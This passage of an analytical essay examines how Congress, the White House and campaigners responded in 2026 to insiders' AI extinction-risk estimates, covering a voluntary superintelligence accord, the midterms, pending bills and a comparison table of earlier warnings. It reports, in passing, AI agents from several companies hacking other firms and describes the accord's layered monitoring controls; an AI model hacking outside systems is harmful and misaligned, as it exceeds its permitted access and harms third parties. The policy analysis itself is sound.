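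Campaigners also made little use of the number. On 16 September, eight days after the widely reported warning, a coalition of advocacy groups sent the Senate a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups, including Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, demanded binding government safety standards and independent audits of advanced models. They cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and called the risks "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential" without giving a percentage.

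### A voluntary accord

Trump held his own event on 29 September. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks both, and a board committee oversees all three. The company's controls should also keep its systems from unintentionally hacking others, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

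Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

The accord was still a change for a president who had called the fear a hoax two weeks earlier. On the scale of political will, though, it ranks as a public statement. The government gave up nothing, and the companies had already said they wanted outside auditors. The White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents that month, a step Amodei later applauded.

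### The midterms and the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

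That figure is weak evidence of concern about extinction, because the question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for their effect on electricity bills. Someone who wanted cheaper electricity would have given the same answer as someone who feared superintelligence. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

The new majority is large, but it can't regulate AI alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate when everybody votes. That would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

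They also disagreed about procedure. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper wanted a special committee on AI and admitted there was "a perception that we haven't done anything". Lau and colleagues mention that some incoming committee heads in the House lobbied against a similar idea there, to protect their own powers. Cruz disliked the plan too, but hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

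Campaigners also turned to the courts. A lawsuit filed on 12 November cites AI company leaders' own warnings about the technology. Such warnings may be more useful to a plaintiff than to a senator, because they can help show that a company knew about a danger, whether or not they include a percentage.

The same month, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel to his essay. He argued that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and rejected the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He listed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier.

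He is right that a single probability can hide the effect of policy, but he could have estimated the risk with and without his five measures in place, as Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to do. Instead, he wrote that good choices can make the risks "very small".

By early December, Congress had still not passed a law governing the development of frontier AI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes several bills and drafts in circulation, some with support from both parties, but no consensus on their main ideas. Lawmakers hadn't decided whether a federal law should override state laws. The only binding rules from that week in September were Californian, including the two laws on auditors that Governor Newsom signed. California's legislature finishes for the year at the end of August, so it had passed them before Coxon resigned.

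Hubinger's number had also dropped out of the discussion. AP quoted Amodei's 1 in 4 estimate from the previous year to show that industry leaders were worried. Stuart Russell compared the companies' plans to Russian roulette, which implies a risk of about 17% with one bullet in six chambers. Sanders gave no probability when he told the Senate that week that it was "insane" to keep building a technology that many experts say nobody can control.

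### What else could explain the response

Several things happened at once in September, so the most useful evidence comes from earlier occasions when only some of them happened. Musk's estimate to Cruz, Amodei's 25% and the figure Geoffrey Hinton gave on CNN on 12 August 2026 were all at least as large as Hubinger's. Insiders had also warned the public before. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) mentions Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024.

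| Occasion | New estimate of 10% or more | Researcher quits in protest | AI agents had recently hacked a company | Visible response in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike leaves OpenAI, 2024 | No | Yes | No | Little |
| Musk's answer to Cruz, 2025 | Yes | No | No | Little |
| Amodei's 25%, September 2025 | Yes | No | No | Little |
| OpenAI admits the hack, July 2026 | No | No | Yes | The AI Kill Switch Act |
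| Hinton's 10–20%, August 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Little that cited the number |
| Coxon and Hubinger, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dozens of proposals |

Hinton's remark in August is the closest comparison to the September warning. Hinton is much more famous than Hubinger, his estimate was about as high, and the hack was already public, yet his remark caused no comparable stir. The obvious difference is that in September a researcher had resigned and two insiders had spoken from within one of the leading companies. The News International and several politicians credited the resignation with bringing senators together.

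There are other differences, though. Hinton had been giving similar numbers for years, and called them wild guesses in the same interview. Congress is usually away in August. By September, Anthropic and Meta had admitted to hacks by their own systems, and the elections were closer. Hubinger's estimate also had a ten-year deadline, which makes it more alarming than the same percentage with no date. The table does not include a resignation that came soon after a hack but gave no probability, which is the one case that would settle the question.

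Hubinger may still have contributed something that Coxon couldn't, which was confirmation from a current team leader at Anthropic that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone. Coxon had left, so his former employers could have dismissed him as disgruntled. Hubinger's confirmation would have been newsworthy without a percentage, but the percentage put it in headlines around the world. *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) quotes his estimate and then presents Sanders's call for a briefing as a response to the warnings. This is the best evidence that the number reached the Senate. But Sanders had written to the heads of AI companies in August, and he and Representative Greg Casar had announced their ban on superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned.

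Most of the other bills were also older than the warning. On 23 July, the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the Frontier Act, which would require audits and let the government suspend a company's work in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Thune told Reuters that month that his bill would address "catastrophic risks". The Stop Rogue AI Act came the day after the resignation, but its sponsors cited the Hugging Face hack, and two members from different parties are unlikely to have written a bill in a day.

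The hack can't explain all of the activity on AI regulation either, because some of it came before OpenAI disclosed the hack. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a week in early June when the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation, and Obernolte and Trahan had a draft bill. Later that month, as Scribner recounts, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline. This was a stronger use of government power than anything Washington did to an AI company in the weeks after Hubinger's post.

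Attention was already rising before September, and the two posts brought a sudden increase. The 10 percent figure probably made that increase somewhat larger by giving editors a headline. Of the proposals that followed, the Sanders and Casar ban on superintelligence came closest to addressing Hubinger's fear, but they had announced it before he gave his estimate.
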